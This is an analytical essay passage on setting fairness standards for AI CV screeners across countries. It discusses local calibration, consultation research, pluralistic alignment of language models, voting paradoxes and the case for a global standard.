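*Align AI to Our Aspirations* applies this argument to whole populations. It cites a 2019 Transparency International survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon and 25% in Jordan had used personal connections to get public services. The paper describes this as a rational response to bad institutions and warns that an AI that helps people "adapt to hiring as locally practiced" would help sustain the practice. But people who use connections don't necessarily approve of them, so the figures support the view that behaviour is a poor guide to values more strongly than the view that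 majorities hold bad values.

Outsiders can also use the idea of adapted preferences as an excuse to ignore any community opinion they dislike. Asking what people would want if they were rational and well informed only partly solves this problem because, as Gabriel notes, Hume thought that someone with full information and good reasoning could still have any goal, including a harmful one.

A more modest use of Sen's idea is to doubt people's acceptance of a bad deal but not their complaints, because the adaptation he describes makes people ask for less than they deserve. A company should take a minority's objections seriously and be wary of relying on its silence. It could also tell people the selection rates and ask again, since someone who accepted "a few points for language" may think differently about rates of 10% and 26.7%.

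### The charge of moral imperialism

Many people outside the West see "universal" AI ethics as a way of exporting Western values. Most participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), an interview study of how people in different contexts understand AI ethics, saw bias as a form of "epistemic imperialism", in which AI systems put some societies' knowledge and values above others'. Their complaint is about power as well as bad data, so adding more local CVs to the training set wouldn't fully address it.

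The history of AI ethics partly supports the charge. In the review that Gabriel discusses, companies produced the largest share of the 84 AI ethics documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. Exporting a standard can also cause practical harm. For example, an American-style check for race and gender bias can miss discrimination against Dalits.

Some arguments for home-country standards also come close to assuming that the home country is morally ahead. Donaldson distinguishes conflicts caused by differences in economic development from those caused by differences in culture. In *Inverting Donaldson's Framework*, Stark (2015) treats the cultural conflicts, as a thought experiment, as differences in *cultural* development. A critic of imperialism would object to that, but the home country need not be the more developed one. South Africa's law,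 for example, counts people as suitably qualified if they could learn the job in a reasonable time, and a foreign company might learn from it.

The best reply to the charge that a foreign developer is imposing its values is that the minority's objection to the screener is also local. The applicants who lose out live in the country, and they wanted jobs without a foreign company's prompting. If imposing values on people who reject them is domination, a majority can dominate a minority just as a foreign developer can dominate a country. A developer that defers to "the culture" is therefore taking one side in a local dispute.

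Refusing to supply something also differs from forcing people to adopt an alternative. If a developer leaves out the language points, the employer can still buy other software or hire by hand. This reply weakens as the market becomes more concentrated, because a refusal by the only two or three suppliers is close to a ban.

These replies defend a minimum standard and little more. A developer that forced equal opportunity on French employers would be overruling a local choice between measures that reasonable people can defend, not protecting a minority from oppression. In that case, the charge of imperialism seems fair.

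### When deference is profitable

Donaldson asks whether a company should "go along with a host country's discriminatory employment practices". A company has a reason to say yes if going along is cheaper. Employers may like the language points because they make training easier, and the developer may like them because employers will pay for them. Both can then describe a commercial decision as respect for local culture.

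One test of whether the company follows local norms is whether it still does so when that costs money. If it accepts the language points in one country but fights hiring targets in South Africa, where the law supports them, it isn't basing its decisions on local norms.

Companies often reply that a competitor will supply the software if they don't. This may be true, and a company that keeps supplying it might reduce the harm. But then it should be able to show that the harm has fallen, for example by publishing selection rates before and after. The reply is also about consequences, so it doesn't show that the majority had the authority to approve the screener.

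Pak-Hang Wong's publicity condition would make this kind of excuse harder to use. A company would have to explain in plain language who gains and who loses from its choice of measure, and the choice would be illegitimate otherwise. In the example, the company would have to admit that the language points cut a qualified minority applicant's chances from 25% to 10% without increasing the number of qualified people it hired. Some companies lack the data to calculate such figures or aren't allowed to hold it, so the condition may require help from a regulator or another outside body.

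### What rejected applicants can demand

Applicants, employers, citizens and developers all have legitimate claims to different things. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz trace employers' claims to property rights and freedom of contract, which give employers an interest in finding good staff and checking qualifications. Employers can therefore decide that a job requires accounting skills, but these claims don't entitle them to decide that discrimination is fair.

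Citizens have a claim to make the laws that govern employers in their country. A citizen who will never apply for the job still has an interest in living in a fair society, but has much less at stake in a particular decision than an applicant. Developers, like any supplier, can refuse to build something they consider wrong. They have no special claim to decide how everyone else should hire, even though their default settings may determine this in practice.

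*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This differs from counting votes, because even if a million people mildly like the language points, their preferences don't add up to a claim on anyone's job. On Broome's view, 400 equally qualified applicants plausibly have equal claims to the 100 jobs, and even a lottery that gave each of them a 25% chance would treat them more fairly than the screener does.

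Rejected applicants have a special claim to a justification because they lose out under a rule that they usually had no part in choosing. Those who get the job have less to complain about, and the employer can change the rule. Consenting to the use of their data can't replace a justification because, as Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz point out, applicants often can't refuse without hurting their chances.

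The claim becomes stronger when many employers use the same software. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, describe CV screeners as bottlenecks, narrow places that people have to pass through to reach many different opportunities. Consider a qualified minority applicant with a 10% chance at each of five employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one offer is

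$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If all five use the same screener and it always gives the same answer, the chance is still only 10%. A bad rule is a nuisance at one employer but can shut somebody out of an occupation if every employer uses it. Jain and colleagues adopt the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's principle that a society should have several sources of authority over what people value and how they reach it. That principle is a reason not to let any one developer or government set the standard for every employer.

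Binns (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that people who make decisions with algorithms owe those affected a justification that meets the standard of public reason, the democratic ideal that rules should rest on grounds that people with different beliefs could accept. An employer could meet this standard by telling a rejected applicant that the job requires accounting and that their test showed they can't yet do it. Saying that most people in the country are happy with the software would not be enough, because it gives a rejected minority applicant no reason to think the rule is fair to them.

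An individual explanation isn't enough, however. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that common ways of explaining government algorithms can leave people dependent on experts and officials, and argues that explanations should help the public scrutinise those in power. The same applies to employers. An applicant might learn from a rejection letter that they lost points for their first language, but they would need published selection rates to discover that qualified applicants who share that language have less than half the majority's chance of being selected.

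## Proposals for setting the standard locally

Local calibration means setting part of a hiring algorithm's fairness standard separately for each country or community where employers use the algorithm, above a shared minimum. Researchers have tested parts of this process, including workshops with job applicants, questionnaires that link opinions to fairness measures, and language models trained on national surveys. None of the projects described here extended to real hiring decisions, so an example is the best way to show how the process would work.

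### The procedure, applied to 300 applicants

A full version would have six steps:

1. Fix a floor that no local choice can override, such as a ban on rejecting people for traits unrelated to the job.
2. Choose the protected groups, which might include castes in India and age groups in Denmark.
3. Consult people who could apply for the jobs, and report the views of small groups separately.
4. Turn their answers into a fairness measure and a permitted gap.
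5. Select the best candidates that this limit allows.
6. Publish the selection rates, check them regularly, and revise the standard when opinions or circumstances change.

The fifth step is a constrained choice. Let $S$ be a possible selection, $Q(S)$ the number of qualified people in it, and $g_c(S)$ the gap between groups under the measure that country $c$ has chosen. The employer looks for

$$\max_S \; Q(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \in F \;\text{ and }\; g_c(S) \le \varepsilon_c$$

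Here $F$ contains every selection that meets the floor, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the country's permitted gap. Only the protected groups, the measure and the permitted gap vary between countries.

In the earlier example, there are 60 places, and 100 of the 200 men and 20 of the 100 women are qualified. A perfect screener that selects $w$ women can fill every place with a qualified person as long as $w$ is no more than 20. Each woman selected beyond that reduces the number of qualified hires by one.

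| Local measure | Men and women hired | Qualified hires | Chance for a qualified man | Chance for a qualified woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 50 and 10 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| Demographic parity | 40 and 20 | 60 | 40% | 100% |
| Equal number | 30 and 30 | 50 | 30% | 100% |

Demographic parity costs the employer nothing here. The cost falls on ten qualified men who would have had jobs under equal opportunity. Equal number costs ten qualified hires as well. (A real screener makes mistakes, so the employer would start paying earlier. To find a twentieth woman, it would have to go further down a list on which some of the names are wrong.)

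The permitted gap depends heavily on the measure. In percentage points, and for up to 20 women, the gaps are

$$\text{demographic parity: } |30 - 1.5w| \qquad \text{equal opportunity: } |60 - 6w|$$

With a limit of five points, demographic parity allows from 17 to 23 women, and the employer would lose no qualified hires by choosing 17 to 20. Equal opportunity allows only 10. Asking people how large a gap they would accept is therefore not very useful until they have settled on a measure.

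*Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* describes an existing ranking method, DetGreedy, that could carry out the selection. It repeatedly picks the most relevant remaining candidate while keeping the number from each group between a minimum and a maximum, which for women would be 17 and 23 here. Some countries' laws would not let an employer use it.

The floor also needs care, because setting it as a number can mean choosing a fairness measure without saying so. A rule that no group's qualified applicants may have less than half the chance of selection of another's would prohibit the screener that gave extra points to native speakers. But it would also prohibit exact demographic parity in the 300-applicant case, where qualified women have more than twice the chance of qualified men. Of the selections within five points of demographic parity, the rule would allow only the one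 with 43 men and 17 women. It seems safer for the floor to require employers to show that each criterion relates to the job, and to use selection rates to trigger investigations.

### What consultation has produced so far

Value sensitive design is a method for building people's values into a technology from the start. Designers identify the values at stake, find out what the people affected think, and look for technical methods that support those values. *Shifting Paradigms* (Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU-funded BIAS project applied this method to hiring.

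The project's consultation was substantial. *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a survey aimed at 4,000 people, fieldwork in five countries and two rounds of workshops. The workshop plan on CORDIS gives a figure of at least 490 participants, but this probably counts people twice. SwissCore's *Fighting Bias in AI Tools for Recruitment* lists seven national groups, and seven groups of 35 attending two workshops each would add up to 490. The plan may have involved only about 245 people, since the organisers wanted the same people both times.

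Puttick and colleagues conclude from the literature and their own research that applicants want decisions to reflect their knowledge, skills and effort. Applicants also want job-related criteria, the same process for everyone and a chance to show what they can do. HR staff want the most capable candidate and see diversity as desirable, but balance it against the company's culture. Workshop participants raised more specific problems, such as applicants who paste the job advertisement into their application in invisible text to raise their score. Some worried that one model would leave out the same kinds of people every time, whereas several human evaluators may compensate for each other's biases.

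An employer could follow all of this and still not know whether to hire 10 women or 20. Puttick and colleagues wouldn't necessarily see that as a failure, because they think fairness measures are useful for exposing unfair models but shouldn't become targets for "blind optimization". They prefer software that shows recruiters several shortlists, each based on a different balance of values, and leaves people to debate them. This has some appeal for a small employer with time to deliberate, but somebody still has to pick a shortlist. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether the consultation made any difference.

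The project's prototype works by comparing each applicant with past ones. For applicants $X$ and $Y$, it calculates

$$\text{similarity}(X,Y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x_i, y_i)$$

where $s_i$ is how similar they are on one feature, such as education, and $w_i$ is how much that feature matters. The software retrieves about ten of the most similar past applicants and combines the decisions on them to place the new applicant on a shortlist, on a longlist or in a reject pile. If even the closest matches are quite different, it can flag the applicant for a person to examine instead of rejecting someone merely for being unusual.

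The weights came from workshops and surveys with HR staff at one partner company. This is a kind of local calibration, but it reflects the judgment of the people doing the hiring. Puttick and colleagues acknowledge that past decisions may have been unfair and that some features the HR staff rated highly, including university name, district and foreign languages, could stand in for protected groups. If recruiters used to reject good applicants from one district, relying on the ten nearest matches would lead the software to repeat the pattern.

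Job seekers' complaints suggest a much longer list of protected groups. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* draws on 216,441 posts from r/jobs, a Reddit forum. A classifier marked 28,567 of them as being about fairness in hiring, and the researchers read and coded 870. Posters complained about bias based on age, sex and ethnicity, but also on appearance, family situation and where they lived. They also objected to how employers interpreted qualifications and to the imbalance of power between employers and job seekers. The data didn't include posters' countries, so they can help decide what to ask in a national consultation but can't replace one.

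Some requests can't be expressed as a fairness measure. At a workshop in Berlin in July 2026, job seekers and recruiters consistently stressed the value of talking in person, according to WIDE+'s *Jobseekers and recruiters came together to tackle barriers to non-discriminative AI-assisted hiring* (2026). A local standard might need a rule about human contact as well as a fairness measure and a permitted gap.

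### Turning answers into a measure and a gap

The most direct method is to ask people to rate plain statements about fairness, then identify the measure behind each statement. Burda and van Otterloo did this in a survey of 51 people and used the ratings to recommend requirements for engineers. Their example dataset shows that the measures people favour can conflict, so one system may be unable to satisfy two statements that both rate highly.

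People also describe fairness measures without being asked to. One person Kaya and Bogers interviewed in Denmark said that if five of 25 qualified candidates were women, it would be normal for one in five of those contacted to be a woman. This describes equal opportunity in everyday language and is easier to understand than the definition. Questions phrased this way would make a good starting point for a national survey.

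There is less evidence on permitted gaps. In *I think this is fair*, the credit study whose participants mixed several measures, 26 people also chose the protected groups and permitted gaps. On average, each person selected about six attributes, and 15 people included whether an applicant had given a telephone number. The average permitted gap was 6% for the measure most often chosen for age and 3.2% for equalised odds between foreign and other workers, stricter than the 10% or 20% that developers often allow. Nobody chose demographic parity. The study was about credit, but people probably aren't much more relaxed about jobs.

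Limits this strict can be impossible to meet in a small applicant pool. If only five qualified women apply, hiring one more or one fewer changes their selection rate by 20 percentage points, so there may be no way to keep the gap within 3.2 points. A workable standard would apply the limit to a year's hiring instead of a single vacancy, or widen it for small groups.

People may also misunderstand what they are choosing. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing four fairness measures for software that suggests vacancies. Forty-two of the 70 participants identified the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. But the median score on a test of understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard and only 43% after, and the HR employees did no better than the job seekers.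 Participants who were already familiar with such measures felt more confident but did not understand much more.

(The topic is confusing for specialists too. Verheyden and colleagues give the example of someone who wrongly believes that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair. By the paper's own definition, that person would be right, since low ratios are the bad ones.)

Verheyden and colleagues recommend using short comprehension checks and giving more weight to people who understand the measures. The checks are a good idea, but the weighting is risky. Graduates in Sasaki and colleagues' survey chose equal opportunity more often than other respondents, so if they also do better on the checks, weighting by score could move the result towards that measure. Weighting could also reduce the influence of people with little schooling, who may be the people the standard should protect. Explaining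 the measures again until nearly everyone passes would be slower but fairer.

### Language models that adapt to a country

A vendor that builds its product on a general-purpose language model also imports values from the model's developer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the usual result a "Silicon Valley default". Some developers publish the values they want their models to follow, which helps a vendor know what it is buying. But the vendor can't tell from a general commitment to fairness whether the model will count a career break against an applicant, and a model may not behave as its developer intended. The test of Chinese models on two values questionnaires suggested that switching to a regional model may not help much.

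Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems represent people with different values instead of an average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three types of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

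Steerable pluralism is the best fit for hiring. An Overton model could help recruiters by showing them several defensible shortlists, but the employer would still have to choose one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives. Distributional pluralism would work badly in hiring because an applicant's chances would depend on which fairness standard the software happened to apply. If 60% of a country favoured equal opportunity and 40% favoured demographic parity, the software would switch between the two at random.

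A model that changes its answers when told the user's country isn't necessarily representing that country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring whether it has moved in the right direction:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

$P_0$ is the frequencies of the model's default answers, $P_g$ is their frequencies after the model is told to represent group $g$, and $P_H^g$ is the frequencies of the group's real answers. $D$ is the distance between two sets of frequencies. Suppose that people in a country are split evenly between equal number and equal opportunity, and that a model chooses equal number 20% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told the country. Naming the country has changed the model's answers a lot, but toward a national stereotype, so their distance from public opinion has grown from 0.3 to 0.4 and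 $\Delta_g$ is −0.1.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that had both a clear type of pluralism and human data for comparison. Several of these compare countries, but the closest recent work concerns values in general. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned answers from a large international values survey into about 500,000 training examples representing 20 countries. They trained separate versions of a model for five countries and tested them on 900 dilemmas, which can include whether employees should get equal or merit-based bonuses. Training reduced the distance from a country's published cultural profile by up to 27.7% relative to the comparison methods. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 evaluators also judged the trained models' answers more representative of their national values.

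This shows that a survey can shift a model's values, but not that the shift would make hiring fairer. The cultural profiles came from middle managers, who are more likely to be choosing applicants than applying. The evaluators judged which answer was more typical of their country, not which one they agreed with, and they saw only the dilemmas where the two models differed most.

The format of the training data can also hide disagreement. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes adapting one model to value judgments from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Five people answered each Indonesian question, so the data can show where they disagreed. Each Chinese question had a single correct answer, so the format makes China look unanimous even if people there disagree.

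Changing the model's values may be the wrong way to choose a fairness measure, though. A measure describes a whole set of selections, and a model that scores one CV at a time has no count of the women it has already put through. Ordinary software can count the selections afterwards and produce 30 men and 30 women, which telling the model to follow French values can't do. Changing its values is more relevant to how it judges each candidate, such as whether it treats modesty in an interview as good manners or as a lack of confidence.

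Results alone may not show which values a model is using. In one area that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested, models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. An auditor should therefore also test a screener on invented applicant pools in which the local measure and competing measures would lead to different selections.

### Votes that go round in circles

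Consultation can produce perfectly clear answers that still don't add up to a choice. Suppose that a country contains three equally large blocs with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Equal number | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
| Bloc 2 | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal number |
| Bloc 3 | Equal opportunity | Equal number | Demographic parity |

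Two thirds of people prefer equal number to demographic parity, two thirds prefer demographic parity to equal opportunity, and two thirds prefer equal opportunity to equal number. Whichever measure the employer adopts, two thirds would prefer one of the others. Holding the votes one after another only hides the problem. The measure left out of the first vote always wins the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

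This is Condorcet's paradox, and other voting rules can't completely avoid problems of this kind. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) explains that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent overall ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding giving one person all the power, and comparing two options using only people's rankings of those two.

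But cycles may be uncommon. If each of three blocs picked a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Nobody has reported whether real opinions about hiring form a cycle, though Sasaki and colleagues could check using the ratings they collected.

The best remedy is to ask people which results they prefer. In the 300-applicant case, the three measures mean hiring 30, 20 or 10 women. Bloc 3 would have to want 10 women most, 30 next and 20 least, which is rather odd. Most people probably have a favourite number and like other numbers less the further they are from it. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) studies preferences with this shape. When everyone has such preferences, cycles can't occur, and the median person's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. With equal blocs favouring 10, 20 and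 30 women, the median is 20, which is demographic parity. The survey would need to repeat the question with other applicant pools to find a general rule.

If a cycle remains, one option is to keep the current standard unless some alternative beats all the others. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) discusses this rule, but it gives a company with a bad standard a reason to hope for a cycle. A better tie-breaker is to choose the standard with the smallest maximum loss, as in Pak-Hang Wong's procedure. Among qualified applicants, the largest loss is 10 percentage points under demographic parity, 20 under equal number and 50 under equal opportunity. This also favours demographic parity, though supporters of equal opportunity could reply that qualified women never had a claim to a 100% chance while qualified men got 40%.

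### One shortlist for two countries

Now suppose that the 300 applicants come from two countries with different standards and that all of them are competing for the same 60 remote jobs. If the employer applies both standards to the whole shortlist, the results are poor:

| Standards to satisfy | Best possible shortlist | Qualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | 40 men and 20 women, 12 of the women unqualified | 48 of 60 |
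| Equal opportunity and equal number | 30 men and 30 women, 24 of the women unqualified | 36 of 60 |
| Demographic parity and equal number | None | – |

No shortlist of only qualified people satisfies any of these pairs exactly. The last pair is impossible even if the shortlist includes unqualified people, because when twice as many men as women apply, choosing equal numbers of each means choosing a larger share of the women.

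Looser limits on the gap between men and women would make it easier to satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity. Hiring 48 men and 12 women, all of them qualified, leaves a gap of 12 points under each measure, and no other shortlist of qualified people comes as close to satisfying both. But 12 points is more than developers usually allow, and two to four times the average limits in the credit study.

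The employer could also divide the places between the two countries in advance. If the countries supply identical halves of the pool and get 30 places each, the employer can hire 25 men and 5 women from the country that prefers equal opportunity, and 20 men and 10 women from the one that prefers demographic parity. Each country gets its own standard, but a qualified woman has a 50% chance of being hired in the first country and a 100% chance in the second. She could reasonably object that where she lives shouldn't affect her chances of getting a remote job.

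The least bad remedy is probably to base the standard on the job instead of the applicant. An employer hiring for an office in Paris would use the French standard for everyone who applies, wherever they live. For remote jobs, the employer would have to choose one standard and announce it before anyone applied. Some applicants would still face a rule that people in their country reject, so the minimum standard has to protect them too.

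### Opinions below the floor or out of date

A standard that closely follows public opinion will do so even when that opinion is harmful. The language-points screener, for example, had 80% approval. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributional model expresses common opinions more often than rare ones, even when the common ones are harmful. If a fifth of people thought employers should reject married women, such a model would apply their view to roughly one decision in five.

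The constrained choice deals with this by checking the floor separately, so no amount of support can justify an exception. This works only if somebody other than the employer and its vendor decides whether a selection respects the floor. It also requires data about the right groups. Sasaki and colleagues didn't ask French respondents about race, for legal reasons, so their survey can't show whether black and white people in France want different standards. A regulator could commission interviews with groups that surveys miss and let people complain about a criterion without first proving a statistical gap.

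Even a good standard can go out of date as people's views and applicant pools change. Ten of the 26 participants in *I think this is fair* changed their priorities during a single session, mostly by moving one attribute up or down, and views across a country can change over years. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer implements demographic parity as "hire 40 men and 20 women". If 150 of each apply the next year, the same setting would select 27% of the men and 13% of the women. The software should store the fairness measure and recalculate the numbers for each pool.

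An expiry date is the simplest protection. The standard could lapse after two or three years unless a new consultation renewed it, and it could be reviewed sooner if the law changed or selection rates moved sharply. Small changes in opinion shouldn't trigger a revision, since two random samples of 1,000 people can easily differ by four percentage points by chance. With samples of 240, the number of French respondents who passed Sasaki and colleagues' comprehension test, the difference can easily be about nine points.

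### The case for one global standard

A single worldwide standard would avoid most of these problems. Applicants from different countries could share a shortlist, auditors could compare employers everywhere, and a company couldn't present the cheapest option as respect for local culture. It would also remove the need to consult people about measures that many of them don't understand. The evidence that countries want different measures is fairly limited, and opinions vary a lot within each country.

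The biggest objection to a compulsory global standard is that somebody would have to choose it, and any choice would overrule people with a reasonable alternative. A mistake would also affect far more people than a mistake in a local standard. Jain and colleagues judge how severely a decision point restricts opportunity by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. A compulsory global standard would do badly on both measures.

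Jain and colleagues' argument supports variety among the employers that one person could apply to, so it favours national standards less than it first seems to. If every French employer uses the same rule, a French applicant gains no freedom from Japanese employers using a different one. Providing that variety might mean letting employers within a country choose from several approved measures.

Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* (2026) reports on a discussion of how common technical standards under the EU's AI Act could turn principles like non-discrimination into concrete practices. The speakers wanted worker representatives, equality bodies and affected communities to help write the standards. A common standard for 27 countries will have to cover both France and Malta. In the Eurobarometer survey, people in these two countries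 differed widely in how positively they saw software selecting applicants.

Countries could get much of the benefit of a global standard without a global fairness measure. They could share the floor, the definitions and the format for reporting results, and employers could publish their figures for all four measures regardless of which one they have to meet. These figures would then be comparable between Paris and New York even if the permitted gaps differed, at least for groups that both places allow employers to count.

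Employers would still need a default measure for countries that haven't held a consultation. Most countries will probably be in that position for a long time, because consultation is slow and expensive and no company is obliged to wait for it. Whoever chooses the default would in practice set the standard for most of the world's applicants.
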